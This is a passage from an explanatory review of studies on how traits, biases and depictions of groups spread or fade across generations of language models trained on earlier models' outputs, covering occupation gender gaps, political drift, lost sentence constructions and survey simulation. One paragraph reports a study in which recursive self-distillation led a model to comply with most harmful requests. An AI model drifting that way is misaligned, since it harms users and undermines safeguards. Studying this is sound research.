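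A simplified calculation helps to explain the difference. Let *s<sub>n</sub>* be the strength of a trait in generation *n*, with zero for the base model. Imitation moves a student some fraction *c* of the way from its starting point to its teacher. Preference training instead pushes the student by some amount *k* away from the rejected answers and towards the preferred ones. The next generation's strength, *s*<sub>*n*+1</sub>, is then:

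| | Restart from the base | Continue from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | *c s<sub>n</sub>* | *s<sub>n</sub>* |
| Preference training | *k* | *s<sub>n</sub>* + *k* |

When each student restarts from the base model and imitates its teacher, it copies only part of the trait, so the trait fades over the generations unless *c* is close to 1. A student that starts from its teacher's weights and imitates that teacher already matches it, so training leaves the trait unchanged. Preference training that restarts from the base model has the same effect in every generation. The effects accumulate only when preference training continues from the previous generation's weights.

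The penalty for diverging from a reference model doesn't prevent this, because each cycle's reference is the model at the start of that cycle. In the continued version, the reference therefore changes along with the trait.

In real training, both *c* and *k* vary, and in the owl lineages the fraction of the probe score that survived each step rose from about 0.955 in the early generations to 0.985 in the later ones. But the table agrees with another of Roe and colleagues' results, that continued document training produced no growth. Continuing to train the same model is evidently not enough, and something also has to push it in the same direction each time. In the preference experiments, the researchers supplied that push by always preferring the newest model's answers. Real users might do the same for flattery or warmth, but they would probably tire of a model that brought up destiny in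 every answer.

The push can also come from a source that looks harmless. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), a model repeatedly learned to answer as it would have if its prompt had contained an added innocuous remark. Nobody had instilled a harmful trait, and at first the model refused the harmful requests it trained on. In the strongest cases, it eventually complied with most of the harmful requests in a standard test, and with enough further training its output turned into nonsense. The model was still imitating a teacher, but the remark always made the teacher slightly different from the student, so each round added a small push. The result depended on the remark and on the training questions, and harmless questions chosen at random did not produce it.

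Developers can therefore help keep a trait from growing by restarting each generation from a base model that doesn't have it. This doesn't guarantee that the trait will disappear, as the owl example shows.

### Why an owl is only a stand-in for people

An owl preference is convenient to study because the base model shows no sign of it, so any owl answer must be due to the lineage. By contrast, the base model already contains most of a picture of people, including how they live and what they believe. Each generation starts from a fresh copy of the base, which restores that knowledge along with the base's mistakes. A lineage can therefore lose only the knowledge about people that generation zero had and the base lacked, such as a correction to the base's stereotype of a small religious community.

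The owl study also measures only how closely a student model matches its teacher, since no favourite animal is correct. In a model's picture of people, a trait that fades could be an accurate belief or a prejudice.

A picture of people also consists largely of proportions and conditions. A good model of a population has to capture that 5% hold a certain view and who they are, whereas the owl teachers gave one answer to every question. A keyword count is too crude to track changes in such details, and it can miss what happens even to a simple preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the outputs of teachers with a favourite city, animal or colour, and checked 30 possible favourites each time. In 75.3% of cases, some other favourite gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could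 raise the probability of green more than that of emerald. If attitudes to people behave the same way, a teacher's bias against one community could reappear in the student as a bias against a neighbouring one, and a test for only the first would miss it.

Some of the traits in these experiments are closer to a picture of people. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested preferences for politicians, which showed a stronger effect overall than preferences for animals. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. Roe and colleagues' misanthropic models had an attitude to humanity as a whole. But a model can acquire a favourite politician without learning anything about that politician's voters, and the misanthropy score measures how cynical an answer sounds, not what the model expects particular people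 to do.

A closer test would start with a group whose opinions the base model gets wrong. Researchers could train generation zero on the group's real survey answers, train a fresh copy of the base model for each later generation on ordinary text written by the previous one, and compare every generation with the survey.

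## What happens to the depiction of groups under repeated training

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used real biographies of people with known occupations to test whether models recognise, for example, male nurses as readily as female nurses. They tested lineages of five generations, in which each model learned from biographies its predecessor had written. The gap in recognition between men and women grew in most lineages, while several ordinary measures of quality improved or changed little.

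### Biographies written by the previous model

The human text came from Bias in Bios, a collection of English professional biographies labeled by gender and by 28 occupations. Some occupations are far more common in it than others, so the researchers took the same number of biographies from each, 27,752 in all. They did not balance the genders within each occupation. About 91% of the nurses in the test set, for example, are women.

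They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on the human biographies. This was generation zero. Each later generation learned from a new set of the same size, which the previous model wrote in one of two ways:

- From openings: the model received the first 30 tokens of each human biography and wrote the rest. The opening stayed in the training text, so on average about 48% of each biography was still human.
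- From examples: the model saw three human biographies of people in an occupation and wrote another. The whole of the resulting text was its own.

The lineages also differed in which weights each generation started from. Models in the continuing lineages started from their predecessor's weights, while those in the restarting lineages started from generation zero's, so they inherited only text from the generations in between. Combined with the two ways of writing, this made four lineages. As a control, the researchers kept training another model on the original human biographies.

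For the test, a model read a human biography it had not seen and chose between the real occupation and a fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. For each occupation *c*, the gap *g<sub>c</sub>* is the percentage of men whom the model identifies correctly minus the percentage of women. The overall gap is

$$G=\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c} g_c^2}$$

Squaring keeps a gap in favour of men from cancelling one in favour of women, and gives large gaps the most weight. The values of *G*, in percentage points, were:

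| Generation | Human text only | Continuing, openings | Continuing, examples | Restarting, openings | Restarting, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

All four lineages had a larger gap than the control in every generation for which the control has a value. In three, the gap ended 5 to 6 points above its starting value. In the fourth, which continued from its predecessor and wrote from examples, the gap rose by more than 5 points in two generations and then fell almost back to where it started.

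The smaller differences could be due to chance. According to the paper's description, the two lineages that wrote from openings had the same first generation, since both started from generation zero and used text it had written, but their gaps were 15.8 and 17.5. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the gap grows more when each model continues from the last one. This holds for openings, but only by about two points, and with examples the restarting lineage ended with the larger gap. The evidence better supports the conclusion that model-written biographies widened the gap and further training on human-written ones did not.

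### What ordinary quality checks would have shown

Proskurina and colleagues' main claim is that the gap widens before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The fairest comparison is at generation four, the last with results for the control. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| | Perplexity on training text | MMLU, % | Occupations correct, % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
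| Generation 0 | 16.1 | 42.1 | 80.1 | 13.2 |
| Human text only | 12.0 | 34.6 | 74.3 | 12.6 |
| Continuing, openings | 11.5 | 33.8 | 81.9 | 20.4 |
| Continuing, examples | 11.5 | 26.9 | 76.5 | 13.9 |
| Restarting, openings | 16.0 | 39.3 | 78.5 | 18.3 |
| Restarting, examples | 14.5 | 39.4 | 83.4 | 19.7 |

Perplexity improved in every lineage, but the researchers measured it on the text each model had just trained on. A predecessor's output should be easy for a model to predict, and perplexity on new human text might have worsened, so the improvement is weak evidence of quality. A developer who watched only this measure of perplexity would have had no warning.

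The MMLU scores are not as stable as the paper implies. They fell far in the continuing lineages, with one reaching 24.6% by generation five, which is no better than guessing. But the control also lost 7.5 points, so much of the damage seems to come from repeated training on short biographies, whoever wrote them. At generation four, the lineage that continued and wrote from openings had nearly the same MMLU score as the control and identified more occupations correctly, yet its gap was almost 8 points larger. The restarting lineage that wrote from examples also supports the claim well, because it got better at identifying occupations as its gap grew.

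The other measures of bias are less consistent. CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to the stereotyped version of a sentence, gave 57.8% at generation zero and between 55.6% and 61.6% at generation five, with no clear trend. A second test of gender stereotypes, SoFA, rose in all four lineages and doubled in one, but the researchers report no control for it. The gap between the probabilities a model assigns to men's and women's biographies grew about as much in the control as in the continuing lineages. The case for "fairness collapse" therefore rests mainly on the occupation gap, measured in a very small model.

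### How a small excess could grow among nurses

In the lineage that continued and wrote from openings, the gap for nurses was 8.8 points at generation zero, then 7.0, 8.3, 15.6, 25.4 and 42.8, always in favour of women. The gap for attorneys, in favour of men, rose from 20.5 to 49.0. These two occupations account for about two-thirds of the increase in the sum of squares used to calculate *G*, although the gap also widened in 18 others, often only slightly.

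A simple calculation shows how such growth could happen. There are about 991 nurses in the training set. Suppose that 91 of them are men, as the proportions in the test set suggest, and that each model slightly exaggerates what it learned, so that the odds of a nurse being a woman are 1.2 times as high in its output as in its training text. Generation zero then writes about 77 male nurses, a drop few readers would notice. Generation one, trained on that output, writes 65, and the next three generations write 55, 46 and 39. Each model exaggerates by the same factor, but by generation four more than half of the men are gone. The effect of low-temperature sampling compounds in the same way, whatever the subject.

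This can happen only when the model chooses the nurse's gender. An opening of 30 tokens usually reveals the gender ("She received her BS degree"). The researchers drew the openings from human biographies in every generation, so the number of men could hardly change. Yet the gap for nurses grew most with openings, so any excess there must come from what the model wrote next. Perhaps it continued some men's biographies with a medical degree or a post as a surgeon. The next model would learn that men whose biographies begin like a nurse's are often physicians, and would write more such biographies. Given a real male nurse's biography, it would then be more likely to choose "physician".

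Both accounts are illustrations, because Proskurina and colleagues don't report how many men the models wrote about or what jobs the models gave those men. The gap for a single occupation also varies erratically between generations. In the restarting lineage that wrote from openings, the gap for nurses was 27 points at generation one, 8 at three, 49 at four and 12 at five. With so few male nurses to test, a few changed answers can shift the gap by many points.

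One printed example suggests that descriptions of individuals lose personal detail too. A real dietitian's biography mentions her studies in Italy, her Pilates teaching, her dislike of diets and her four children, whom she is raising as "foodies". Given the same opening, the third-generation model produced text about clinical training, obesity, hypertension and food allergies. As Proskurina and colleagues point out, a single case can't establish a trend, but it illustrates how a model can keep a person's occupation right while replacing her particulars with those of a typical member of the profession.

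### Feedback loops in other models

Concern about such loops is older than language models. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) gives the example of the American "redlining" maps of the 1930s. Banks and government probably used these maps to decide which neighbourhoods should get loans, and so deepened the segregation that the maps recorded. The paper distinguishes three ways a model can distort its successors' training data: its predictions can become labels, its outputs can become training data, and people it serves badly can stop using it and so contribute less data.

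These effects were simulated with chains of classifiers and generators. When the first two acted together on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group vanished from the data.

The third effect appears in a recent experiment on language models. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on American news articles, of which 3,000 leaned left and 2,000 leaned right. Each later generation continued from the previous one and trained on articles that its predecessor had completed. To imitate left-leaning readers who lose interest, the researchers reduced the share of left-leaning prompts every time. A classifier then judged the political leaning of the model's continuations of 1,000 test articles. The share that leaned right was:

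| Training text | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the previous model | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Real articles in the same changing mix | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The share rose by 4 points with training on real articles, which the changing mix could explain. Training on the model's own text added nearly 12 more points. The MMLU score fell by less than 2 points over the three generations, so here too a knowledge test would have been little use as a warning.

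A score for garbled text worsened from 2.54 to 2.25 out of 3, so the classifier may tend to label poor writing as right-leaning. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, an earlier experiment with GPT-2, gives some reason to doubt this, since the model's output leaned further right with each cycle even when its quality was under control.

Some gaps narrow over the generations. In a mathematics task, Wang and colleagues found that the difference in accuracy between easy and hard questions shrank. This compares kinds of question rather than groups of people, and the difference would also shrink if a model lost its ability to solve the easy questions. A similar loss of accuracy may explain the narrowing in the biography lineage whose gap between men and women fell back to 13.5. By then it identified only 71.7% of occupations correctly, and a model can reduce the gap by giving men and women the same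 wrong answers.

### What human text and selection changed

Keeping old data slowed the drift to the right in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Holistic AI tried accumulating data and two other remedies on GPT-2, and none stopped the bias from growing. These results are compatible, because a remedy can slow a drift without stopping it. They also match an early finding about diversity. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained models repeatedly on logical expressions and found that fresh data slowed the loss of diversity without preventing it.

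General ability can hold up for longer. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) added new human text at every stage, while the human share of the training set fell from 100% to about 15%. On tests of facts, grammar and reasoning, they could not reliably detect a decline with fewer than six stages. In the biography experiment, the gap between men and women widened after a single generation. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that a lineage could still pass tests of general ability after the gap between men and women in its outputs had widened.

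To correct a model's mistake about a group, human text has to cover the part that the model gets wrong, so the amount of human text is not all that matters. When the model continued biographies from human-written openings, nearly half of every biography was human text, and the gap still grew. The openings showed the model that some nurses are men, but the model wrote much of what those men went on to do.

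Selecting the training text can help more directly. Wyllie and colleagues reduced the harm to minority groups by filling each training batch by quota, so that every combination of group and label was represented. Wang and colleagues had the model write several continuations of each article. They favoured those that were fluent and kept the article's political leaning, and drew more from the disadvantaged side, which also reduced the bias. Both methods require a developer to know in advance which groups or leanings to protect, so they would not protect a group the developer had overlooked.

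### Which ways of speaking disappear first

A lineage of models can become biased in how it depicts a group, and it can also lose the language in which people express themselves. Guo and colleagues tracked this loss of language over ten generations in their cultural-evolution experiment, which restarted every generation from the same base model. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, had each model continue 50,000 short prompts per generation, and repeated every lineage with five random seeds.

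They tracked 50 English sentence constructions and counted one as surviving for as long as it kept more than half of its original score for diversity. On average, the constructions survived this long:

| Kind of construction | Example | Last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | "Who asked him?" as a rhetorical question | 3.1 |
| Pragmatic | "It was Anna who called" | 4.2 |
| Morphological | "Anna was called" | 6.1 |
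| Syntactic | "Anna called her brother" | 8.7 |

The first two kinds depend on context. "It was Anna who called" makes sense only if someone might have thought another person called. The last kind is correct in almost any setting, and simple sentences like this survived all ten generations.

Rare constructions also disappeared before common ones. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. The automatic parser is somewhat less reliable for rare constructions, but correcting for this would raise the 32% to only about 39%.

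It is unclear how much a construction's dependence on context affects its survival, apart from how rare it is. Across the 50 constructions, frequency in the original text correlated with survival at 0.73, and context-dependent constructions such as rhetorical questions are also rarer than plain statements. Chance losses and low-temperature sampling both remove rare items first, which counts against Guo and colleagues' argument that ordinary model collapse would damage all constructions equally. Comparing pragmatic and syntactic constructions that are equally common would settle the question.

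Word forms became more regular in all three languages tested. The share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% in a set of English verbs, from 48% to 70% in German and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. By generation three, LLaMA-2 wrote "wringed" for "wrung", while the much more common "went" mostly lasted until generation ten. The number of different words in LLaMA-2's text fell from about 28,400 to 14,200.

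### Structure that rises and then falls

One measure did not simply decline. Language has compositional structure when similar meanings take similar forms. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student", for instance, describe the same kind of event and follow the same pattern. Guo and colleagues compared many pairs of sentences and calculated the rank correlation between their differences in meaning and their differences in form. Human texts scored 0.43 on average. The scores for LLaMA-2 were:

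| Generation | All text kept | Random 70% kept | Best 70% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Their explanation comes from experiments on how people pass on artificial languages. Learners simplify what they hear, which at first makes a language more regular. If nobody has to understand the language, learners keep simplifying it until it no longer expresses useful distinctions. Steady amplification of biases, as in the theorem of *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, would not by itself predict the early rise.

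The rise might also come from removing irregularities in the original text. Guo and colleagues tested this by starting other lineages from artificial text that was already completely regular. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The fall is clear, but a rise of 0.02 is weak evidence against this simpler explanation.

Filtering has a much clearer effect. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The next generation learned from the highest-scoring 70%. After ten generations, the text still had about 22,800 different words, and irregular English verb forms had declined by 15% instead of 43%. Discarding 30% at random had almost no effect, so the benefit came from the choice of passages. A judge from another model family gave nearly the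 same result.

However, the filtered text ended up more regular than human writing, with a final score of 0.48, which is above the human average. The filter also could not measure whether a passage described people fairly or accurately, so a clear and consistent biography that repeats a stereotype would pass easily.

### What a loss of pragmatic forms could do to people in the text

Guo and colleagues did not study how their models portray people, so any effect on those portrayals is an inference. People use the vulnerable constructions to show their attitude to what they are saying. "My grandmother, she never trusted banks" sounds like someone talking, and "It was the landlord who lied" places blame on one person rather than another. A later model that had lost these constructions could still report that the grandmother distrusted banks and that the landlord lied, but its characters and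 simulated interviewees would all sound like an encyclopaedia.

The depiction of a group's way of speaking would probably suffer more if the group appears in the training data mainly through interviews and forum posts than if it appears mainly in official prose. Readers might also find it harder to tell an angry person from a satisfied one if both spoke in plain statements. However, a model that seldom writes rhetorical questions may still understand them, especially if each generation starts again from a base model trained on millions of them. An experimenter could test this by giving every generation human messages whose tone depends on such forms.

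### Opinions at each generation

Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to following a group's opinions through successive generations of models, but it measures how far news text leans from a neutral value of 0.5. It has no data on what left-leaning or right-leaning readers think, so a drift to the right could move the model's picture of a group closer to that group's real views or further from them.

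The biographies provide a human standard because the occupations are real, but they contain no opinions. Comparing every generation with a survey of the group would provide a standard for opinions too. It could also show a loss of disagreement within the group, which an average leaning would not show.

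## What released model families show

The lineages described so far were experiments, mostly with small models. Released families such as GPT, Qwen and Llama show what happens at full scale, in models that people use. Comparing successive releases can reveal any narrowing in their picture of people.

Comparing successive releases can show that a model family's picture of people has changed, but it is much worse at showing why. A new release usually differs from the last in its human data, size, architecture and preference training, as well as in any text from earlier models. If a new release describes a religious minority less accurately than its predecessor did, it might have learned from the predecessor's clumsy descriptions, or the developer might have filtered out the forums where members of that minority wrote.

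### Which releases learned from earlier models

We can attribute a change in a released model to inheritance only if we know that the model learned from an earlier one. The DeepSeek-R1 students are a clear case, because DeepSeek named both the teacher and the model each student started from. Hu and colleagues could therefore choose a comparison model for each student, and they found that the students matched human reaction times less well than the comparison models did.

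Li, Zuo and colleagues noted that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 also use on-policy distillation late in training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) cites a March 2026 report on Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 whose title includes "multi-domain on-policy distillation".

An outsider can't reconstruct a model's lineage from the training method alone. The teacher in on-policy distillation could be an earlier release, a larger model from the same year or a specialised copy of the student. The outsider would also need to know how much of the training used the teacher, how the developer filtered the teacher's text, and what human data went into the student's training. For closed models, even basic facts can be missing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to estimate the parameter counts of closed models in *Do LLMs Have Values?*.

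### Do values become more concentrated?

Zhang and colleagues tested 106 models on 242 questions from the World Values Survey, whose latest wave had about 95,000 respondents. They asked each model every question in 625 situations, combining five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy. They then converted the answer probabilities into scores for Schwartz's ten basic values. This gave each model a set of value profiles that can be compared with those of real respondents.

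Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Eleven of the 21 models in the main comparison also varied less than the least varied national group. In Zhang and colleagues' plots, the clouds become denser from GPT-2 to GPT-5, from Qwen-7B to Qwen3-8B and from Llama-7B to Llama 3.1-8B. They also become denser from the base to the instruction-tuned versions of Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The researchers call this "value crystallization".

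The trend is less regular in their numbers than in their plots. Dispersion, the size of a model's cloud, was 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.116 for GPT-4o, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, among the newest models tested, had the highest values in the table, at 0.45 and 0.48.

The distance from the human average did not increase steadily from one release to the next. It was 2.9 for Llama-7B, 4.0 for Llama 2-7B, 2.3 for Llama 3-8B and 1.7 for Llama 3.1-8B. For successive Qwen models of similar size, it was 5.4, 7.1, 4.1 and 5.6. Instruction tuning reduced the distance for Qwen3-8B from 5.6 to 1.8 but increased it for Llama 3.1-8B from 1.7 to 7.7.

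All these dispersions and distances come from a two-dimensional map of the ten values, made with UMAP, which keeps similar profiles close together but can distort distances and densities. GPT-2's wide spread on the map may also simply mean that a 2019 model never trained to follow instructions can't handle a questionnaire.

The way questions were matched to values adds further doubt. Five language models assigned the questions by majority vote. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, another value in Schwartz's theory, covers the welfare of people close to oneself.

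### Why the trend is not evidence of inheritance

Even a perfectly regular trend would not show that distillation caused it. To explain differences between models, Zhang and colleagues fit this equation to a model's score *v* on each value:

$$v=\beta_0+\beta_1\log N+\beta_2\,\text{stage}+\beta_3\,\text{family}+\epsilon$$

*N* is the number of parameters, "stage" records whether the model is instruction-tuned, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. The equation has no term for training on an earlier model's outputs. If such training affected values, its effect would appear in the other terms, most likely the family term.

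Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that preference training rewards positively framed, socially approved answers. The other is that a model can't memorise all its training text, so it has to compress many human views into general rules. The second explanation seems to conflict with their report that larger models' answers are more concentrated, because a larger model can memorise more. Inheritance could also produce the trend, if each release learned from its predecessor's already concentrated answers. The data are compatible with any of these causes or a mixture.

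The study also measures how much a model's own answers change with the situation, which is different from its picture of people. The study did not ask the models to answer as a varied population. A tight cloud means that a model's own answers change little, but a model with steady values could still accurately describe how others disagree.

### Answering as a population and describing one

The base and post-trained versions of one release have the same pretraining data, size and architecture, so comparing them removes many of the differences between releases. Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining, including imitation of good answers, preference training and reinforcement learning.

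Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, made this comparison for three open models. They used 59 questions about the economy that the Pew Research Center had asked American adults, each with four possible answers. They tested the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants, in two ways:

- **Emulation:** The model answers many times in its own words, each time as one interviewed person. A language model sorts the replies into the four options, and the researchers count them.
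- **Estimation:** The model states directly what share of the population would choose each option.

They measured error by the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the human one. The averages were:

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
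| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made emulation much worse in all three models, while estimation improved in two and hardly changed in the third. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimation, had an error of 0.142.

The base models are only modestly successful at emulation. Their error is about the same as the 0.271 that would result from giving each option a quarter of the answers. They do better on a measure that treats "somewhat agree" as closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree", where they beat the equal split in 20 of 21 comparisons.

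Base models also tracked real differences between groups more closely than post-trained models did. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of the six groups, both in the survey and in the model's answers. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.61–0.75 for base models and 0.35–0.59 for post-trained ones. Base models shrank the distances to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. For the 32-billion-parameter pair, however, the correlations were almost equal (0.61 for the base model and 0.59 for the post-trained one), so post-training mainly exaggerated the distances there.

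The two versions also received different prompts. Base models continued a written interview, while post-trained models followed an instruction to play a respondent. This could explain some of the gap, though a second method, based on first-token probabilities, gave similar results.

### Knowing that people disagree

*Speak vs. Know* examines the same contrast within post-trained models. Three of them answered World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. On 37% of questions, the answer to which a model assigned the highest probability differed from the answer for which it stated the highest percentage.

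The stated percentages matched the surveys better overall, scoring 0.84–0.88 out of 1 against 0.77–0.80 for the answer probabilities, but their most likely answers were no more reliable. The advantage came from the spread of the percentages, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common). Entropy averaged 0.77 for human answers, 0.83–0.87 for the stated percentages and only 0.17–0.51 for the answer probabilities.

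The models' estimates reflect that people disagree but overstate how evenly, which can give the models undeservedly high scores. When OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct was given no instruction about nationality, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its stated percentages among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers happen to be spread almost evenly, so a near-even guess fits them well.

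*Speak vs. Know* includes no base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the gap. But together with the matched pairs, it makes a reasonable case that a model can lose the ability to speak as a varied population and still describe that population fairly well.

### How post-training could narrow the answers

Preference training rewards some answers over others, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *r(y)* is the reward for answer *y*, *p*<sub>0</sub> the starting model's probability and *β* the strength of the penalty, the best possible distribution is

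$$p(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}p_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

In the example of care for an elderly parent, suppose a base model answering as random citizens reproduces the true shares of 70% "family", 25% "care home" and 5% "congregation". Raters find "family" warmer and give it one extra point of reward. With *β* = 0.5, the shares become 94.5%, 4.6% and 0.9%.

A model can also be asked what percentage of people give each answer. This question has a correct answer, so raters who check the figures will reward 70, 25 and 5 percent. The same training that makes the simulated citizens nearly unanimous can therefore preserve or even improve the model's description of real citizens.

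Grief-Albert and colleagues discuss another explanation, in which post-training turns the base model's many possible speakers into a single character, the assistant. When asked to play a Republican, the model would then produce an assistant's impression of one. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes all output less varied. The researchers can't yet tell which is right, or at which stage of post-training the variety disappears. They found that a high sampling temperature (1.5) did not restore the variety.

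Distillation could have caused part of the loss. Qwen3's developers use it in post-training, so the post-trained model may have learned some of its uniformity from a teacher model. Comparing the base and post-trained versions can't separate this effect from that of preference training.

### What a successor would learn from the answers

A developer who trains a successor on a post-trained model's answers passes on that model's narrow distribution. If the teacher's simulated citizens say "congregation" 0.9% of the time, the student will learn to say it at the same rate, even if the teacher could have stated the true figure of 5%. Preference training with the same reward would then cut the student's rate to about 0.13%. The losses compound, as they do when people repeatedly select which outputs the next model learns from.

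The student can learn the real shares from the teacher's text only if the text expresses them, as in "about one person in twenty would turn to their congregation". If the student already has this information from its own base model, the new text might narrow the range of its answers without changing the shares it can state, as post-training seems to do. Neither study tested a student model, so this is a prediction.

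The prediction suggests a remedy: ask the teacher what percentage of people would give each answer, then request answers in those proportions, instead of asking it to play a thousand citizens. The student would see minority views more often, though probably too often, because stated percentages tend to be flat. *Speak vs. Know* offers a partial correction by taking a weighted average of the stated percentages and the model's answer probabilities. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, this average had an entropy of 0.73, close to the human 0.75. The method was designed for evaluating models, and nobody has yet used it to write training data.

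### How accurate the picture is to begin with

How much harm faithful copying does depends on how accurate the teacher is. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compares four models with simple statistical methods at predicting how individual people answered a survey. The main rival is a lookup table. For a person of a given age, sex, education and so on, it predicts the most common answer among similar people in the other half of the survey data. The share of answers predicted exactly, in per cent, was:

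| Method | US attitudes | World values |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9 | 38.8 |
| Best model, giving one answer | 58.7 | 24.9 |
| Best model, stating probabilities | 58.9 | 27.7 |
| Weakest model, giving one answer | 49.6 | 17.0 |

On American attitudes, the models only matched the table, and logistic regression, another standard statistical method, beat them all with 62.2%. On values around the world, every model did much worse than the table.

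The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the table uses thousands of real answers to the same question and the models' prompts include none. Exact matching is also a strict measure when a scale has many points. The gap on world values is much smaller when measured by average error, which was 1.83 points for the best model and 1.74 for the table. Still, a developer with access to a survey would get better predictions from a table than from any of these models.

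The models did better on whole populations, especially when they stated probabilities instead of choosing one answer. Stating probabilities reduced the difference between model and human distributions (0 means identical) from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023 for American attitudes. For world values, the difference fell from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04–0.05 for the three models that could reliably produce valid probabilities. The other two studies also found that models did better when they stated probabilities than when they chose an answer.

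The models were less accurate about differences between groups, which they exaggerated two- to fourfold. In effect, they misidentified the group that held an attitude most strongly in 50–72% of cases. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest, so there is no reason to expect a bigger teacher to give a more accurate picture of people.

A smaller study seems at first to contradict this. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used three models to simulate 100 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models tended to keep one view whatever the person's background. For instance, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education had agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls, but the simulated version of him strongly disagreed.

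Both findings can be true, because a model may give nearly everyone the same answer on one question and split people sharply by politics on another. Yu and colleagues attribute the fixed views to preference training, but they tested no base models and so can't rule out the pretraining data as the cause.

### Matched successors

To isolate inheritance, a developer would have to train successors that differ only in whose answers they learn from. The successors would share a base model, prompts, prompt order and preference training, and the answers would be similar in length and quality. *S*<sub>0</sub> would learn from answers written by people, *S*<sub>1</sub> from those of the predecessor, *T*<sub>1</sub>, and *S*<sub>2</sub> from those of another model, *T*<sub>2</sub>, which makes different mistakes about people.

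Comparing *S*<sub>1</sub> with *S*<sub>0</sub> on survey data would show whether model-written answers made the picture less accurate. But *S*<sub>1</sub> might be less accurate simply because model-written text is less varied. To find out whether it learned its predecessor's particular mistakes, one would calculate

$$I=A(S_1,T_1)-A(S_2,T_1)$$

where *A* is how often two models agree on questions that *T*<sub>1</sub> gets wrong. A positive *I* would mean that learning from *T*<sub>1</sub> made a successor share more of its mistakes than learning from *T*<sub>2</sub> did. Several training runs with different random seeds would show how much *I* varies by chance.

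Each successor should answer as individual people and also state the population's percentages, both before and after preference training. If the answers of *S*<sub>1</sub> were already narrower than those of *S*<sub>0</sub> before preference training, the predecessor's text would be the cause. If the two models' answers became equally narrow only after preference training, that training would be the more likely cause.

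The base model should learn only from text that predates the widespread use of language models. Otherwise *S*<sub>0</sub> would already have learned from other models' writing on the web, and the comparison would underestimate the effect of inheritance. Outsiders can't run the experiment on the largest commercial models, because their developers don't release the base versions. An open family such as Olmo would be a better place to start, since its developer publishes the training data as well as the models.
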